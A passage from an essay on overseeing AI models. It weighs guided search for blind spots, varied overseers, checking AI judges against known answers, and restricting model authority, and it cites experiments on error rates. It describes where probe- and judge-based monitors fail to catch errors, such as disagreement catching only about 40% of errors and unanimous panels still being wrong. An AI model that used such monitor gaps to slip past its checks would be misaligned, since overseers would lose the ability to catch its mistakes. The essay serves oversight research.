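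Someone who takes the Go result as a warning would assume that a strong model has serious blind spots and pay people to look for them. A sceptic would put more of the effort into making models accurate, measuring their errors in use and fixing them. The two could agree on much of the practical work, since both need to decide which answers to examine.

Guided search has the best support. It exposed more serious failures than random testing did in both the legal classifier and Leela Chess Zero. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two probes had both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31 to 48 per cent of the claims in the top tenth of its ranking were false, compared with 5 to 18 per cent of claims picked at random. The detector needs the models' activations and examples with known answers, and it performed much worse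 on unfamiliar datasets. An overseer who has neither can still start with the answers that contradict each other.

The evidence for using varied overseers is weaker. In the same experiments, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, so a system that called in a person only when the probes disagreed would miss the other 60%. It makes more sense to choose the most accurate overseer available, then add a second only after measuring how much their errors overlap. Variety may be more useful in training, where Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes.

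A sceptic would naturally check against outcomes, and the forecasting experiments support doing so. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge with known answers separately for every model it grades, because its bias depends on which model it is grading. If people carefully check 400 answers that a judge approved and find 20 errors, the judge's error rate among approved answers is probably between about 3 and 7 per cent. That is precise enough to correct an overall score, but a sample this small would still miss most rare blind spots. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can more than halve the number of known answers required.

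The possibility of hidden blind spots is also a reason to restrict what a model may decide alone. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model that fails simple consistency checks shouldn't be trusted with high-stakes decisions, and that passing them isn't enough to justify that trust. Requiring several models to agree is only a partial safeguard. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If unanimous verdicts had been accepted without review, people would still have had to review the other 681 items, and about 29 errors would have gone uncaught.

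An error rate of 9 per cent might be acceptable for sorting training data but not for deciding who gets bail. The case for restricting use rests on comparing error rates with the harm a mistake could do, since none of these experiments measured what happens when an organisation limits a model's authority. The case is strongest where the right answer never becomes known, because developers then can't use outcomes to find what needs repair.
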